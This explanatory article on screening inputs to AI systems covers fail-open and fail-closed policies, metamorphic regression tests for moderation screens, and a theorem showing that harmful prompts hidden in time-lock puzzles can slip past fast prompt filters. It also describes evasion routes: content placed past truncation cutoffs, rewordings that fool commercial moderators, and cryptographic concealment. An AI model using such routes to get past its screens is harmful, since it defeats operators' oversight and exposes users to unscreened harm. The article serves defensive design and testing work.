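Some inputs can't be fully screened at any stage. A document may exceed a screen's limit, a check may run out of time, or a classifier may return something the software can't interpret. The operator has to decide in advance how the system will handle these cases.

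According to Microsoft's documentation, the content filter on its Azure AI service fails open. If the filter is down or too slow, the request goes through unfiltered and the response carries an error message. A developer whose software ignores that message can't tell an unfiltered response from a filtered one. MITRE's *CWE-636*, another entry in its catalogue of software weaknesses, attributes such designs to a wish to keep systems working and reduce support costs, and warns that they give administrators a false sense of security.

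*PolicyGuard* (2026) takes the opposite approach. It screens programmers' prompts to AI coding tools for confidential data, and blocks a prompt after a timeout, a network error or an unclear verdict. The reasoning is that a leak can't be undone, while a wrongly blocked prompt is only an inconvenience. In Fortinet's *Examples of FortiSandbox availability and scanning results*, whether a file is released or blocked after a timeout depends on one option the administrator can tick.

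Suppose a share q of unread inputs is harmful, a miss does harm H and a wrongful refusal does harm B. Blocking is better than allowing if:

q × H > (1 − q) × B.

If one unread input in 10,000 is harmful, blocking unread inputs makes sense only when a miss is at least about 10,000 times as bad as a wrongful refusal. That may be true of help with a biological weapon but not of a rude message. The harmful share, q, can also rise once attackers learn that the service allows whatever it can't read, so an operator shouldn't rely on an estimate made before then.

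Blocking and allowing aren't the only choices.

| Policy | Safety | Delay and cost | Effect on harmless users |
|---|---|---|---|
| Allow | Unread harm reaches the model | None | None |
| Block | Stops unread harm | Little, apart from complaints | Refuses every long or awkward input |
| Shorten for both | The model receives only what the screen read | Little | Answers may miss something important |
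| Escalate | Depends on the slower check | Highest | A wait, and some refusals |
| Fewer permissions | Limits what planted instructions can do | Little | Some features stop working |

If the screen and the model receive the same shortened text, attackers gain nothing by placing content after the cutoff. But a user who asks whether a contract allows subletting may get the wrong answer if the service removed the page containing the exception. The service should at least tell the user what it removed.

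Escalation can happen in the background. Microsoft's Safe Attachments, an email scanner, can deliver a message immediately, with placeholders for its attachments until the scan finishes. An AI service could similarly answer from the pages it has screened while a slower check runs on the rest. Some inputs will still be too long for the slower check, so the service needs another policy for those.

Restricting permissions works well for AI systems that can take actions. *AuthGuard-R* (2026) describes a gate for robots controlled by language models. If the gate can't verify a command, the robot doesn't carry it out, but can still take a few pre-approved actions, such as stopping, returning to a safe position or asking for help. If the gate crashes, the robot must still be unable to bypass it. A chatbot could likewise lose the ability to send email or run code while it summarises an unscreened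 document.

Restricting permissions doesn't help when the answer itself is harmful, as with instructions for making a weapon. In those cases, shortening or escalation is safer, with blocking as the last resort. For an ordinary document from a stranger, restricting permissions is usually better because it stops the worst outcomes without refusing the request.

### Regression tests for the whole pipeline

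A regression test checks that something that used to work still does. For a screen, the most useful ones start with an input whose correct verdict is known and change it in a way that shouldn't affect the verdict. Software engineers call this metamorphic testing. *An Image is Worth a Thousand Toxic Words* (2023) applies it to image moderation and defines it as changing a test case by a fixed rule, then checking that the two outputs are related as expected. *Metamorphic Testing for Audio Content Moderation Software* (2025) applies it to audio.

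The method has found many errors in commercial screens. In *MTTM* (2023), researchers reworded toxic messages while keeping them toxic, and reported maximum error rates of 83.9% for Google's text moderation, 82.5% for Huawei's and 51% for Baidu's. The products have probably changed since.

For the failures in earlier sections, the tests would look like this:

| Change | Expected result | Likely cause of a failure |
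|---|---|---|
| Add harmless text before or after a harmful passage | Still flagged | Truncation or dilution |
| Move the passage to the start, middle or end, or across a window boundary | Still flagged | Truncation or too little overlap |
| Save a Word file as a PDF, a PNG as a JPEG, or 48 kHz audio at 16 kHz | Same verdict, if the content survives | A preprocessing gap |
| Add harmless text to a harmless document | Still passes | Thresholds that don't suit long inputs |
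| Switch off the screen or delay its reply | The chosen policy applies | An unplanned way of failing open |

These tests should run on the complete service, with files uploaded as a customer would upload them. Cunningham and colleagues found that bugs in the surrounding software could let harmful requests through even when the classifier was sound. A test that sends text straight to the classifier would miss those bugs.

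She and colleagues provide a simple measure, the flip rate, for the share of inputs whose verdict changes. Operators can calculate it on live traffic because it needs no labels, but they still need labels to tell whether a change was for the worse. When She and colleagues added harmless documents to the context of screens that check replies, 8.4% of verdicts changed on average. Of the 150 changes they examined by hand, 64% were from right to wrong.

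The same experiments show why each screen needs to be tested on the task it will perform. The open model GPT-oss-20B was the second most stable of five at judging prompts but the least stable at judging replies.

A language model used as a screen can give different verdicts on the same input. *Are LLM Safety Judges Policy-Invariant?* (2026) measured how often this happened in five models with the setting that controls randomness at zero, and found rates from 0.7% to 6.8%. At a 5% rate, about 50 verdicts would change in a test of 1,000 documents without any added text. Developers should therefore run the unchanged inputs twice and compare the number of verdicts that change after padding with that baseline.

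Padding can also change the correct verdict, since a threat quoted in a news report isn't a threat. *Bidirectional Empowerment of Metamorphic Testing and Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, distinguishes tests in which the output should stay the same from tests in which it should move in a known direction. The second kind can help here because it can reveal an error even when the correct score is unknown, for example when adding a harmful passage to a document lowers its harm score.

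A clean result is good evidence only if it comes from enough tests. A screen with a 1% failure rate would pass 300 independent tests in a row about 5% of the time, so 300 passes are fair evidence of a rate below 1%. Testing thirty versions each of ten documents would give much weaker evidence because, like windows from the same document, the versions aren't independent.

### A mathematical limit on efficient filters

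A screen may lack the computing power to recognise harm even if it receives exactly what the model receives and passes all of these tests. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) proved in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that some language models can't be protected by any prompt filter that runs significantly faster than the model.

The proof relies on time-lock puzzles, a cryptographic method of hiding a message until someone has done a certain amount of computation. The best-known version asks for:

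r^(2ᵗ) mod n,

which means squaring a number r, t times in a row, and keeping only the remainder after division by n each time. The number n is the product of two secret primes. Anyone who knows the primes can take a shortcut, but everyone else has to do the squarings one after another, and extra computers don't speed them up.

For example, suppose the primes are 7 and 11, so n is 77, and r is 2 and t is 10. An outsider has to square r ten times in a row. The puzzle's maker can calculate (7 − 1) × (11 − 1) = 60, divide 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60 to get a remainder of 4, and find the answer as 2⁴ = 16. Real puzzles use primes so large that nobody can work them out from n in practice.

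In the theorem, a harmful request is hidden in such a puzzle, inside a prompt that looks ordinary. The model has enough time to solve the puzzle, but the filter doesn't. The filter therefore can't distinguish the prompt from an innocent one, and must either let it through or block innocent prompts too.

The result assumes that time-lock puzzles exist, meaning that there is no faster way to open them. Cryptographers believe this but haven't proved it. A quantum computer could break the version above, though researchers have since built others that may resist one.

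Ball and colleagues also prove four related results:

- If the model shares a secret key with the attacker, even a filter with much more time fails. This needs only one-way functions, which are easy to calculate and hard to reverse.
- If the model has a public key, the attacker needs no shared secret. This assumes that public-key encryption is secure.
- Some harmful replies are indistinguishable from harmless ones, even to a filter that runs for longer than the model. This applies where harm is itself hard to judge, and again assumes time-lock puzzles.
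- A filter that rewrites prompts instead of rejecting them can fail too, if there is a way of hiding a mark in text that survives the rewriting.

The theorems show that filtering fails for some possible models, but not that it fails for any model in use. Ball and colleagues acknowledge that the model in their proof may behave in a contrived way, since someone would have to build or train it to look for puzzles and follow what it finds inside them. But they argue that contrived weaknesses in cryptography often become real, and cite a flaw in Ethereum contracts that seemed theoretical until someone used it to steal more than $60 million in 2016. The theorems are a good reason not to promise that a prompt filter will stop everything, but they don't measure how much harm an ordinary filter misses.

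Ball and colleagues' proofs don't fully support their broader conclusion that filters outside a model can't make it safe, because a provider can use a screen as capable as the model. They ask why anyone with such a screen would still need the untrusted model, but the two do different jobs, and a provider might accept the cost of running both for its riskiest traffic.

Ball and colleagues point out that where harm is easy to recognise, a filter on the model's replies is trivial to build, at least in theory. An exchange classifier can therefore catch some requests that no prompt filter could, once the model has begun to answer them.

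The results also apply only to filters that can't read the model's internal states. An activation probe can read them, and if the model has opened a puzzle, its states may contain traces of what was inside. The theorems don't guarantee that a probe would find those traces.
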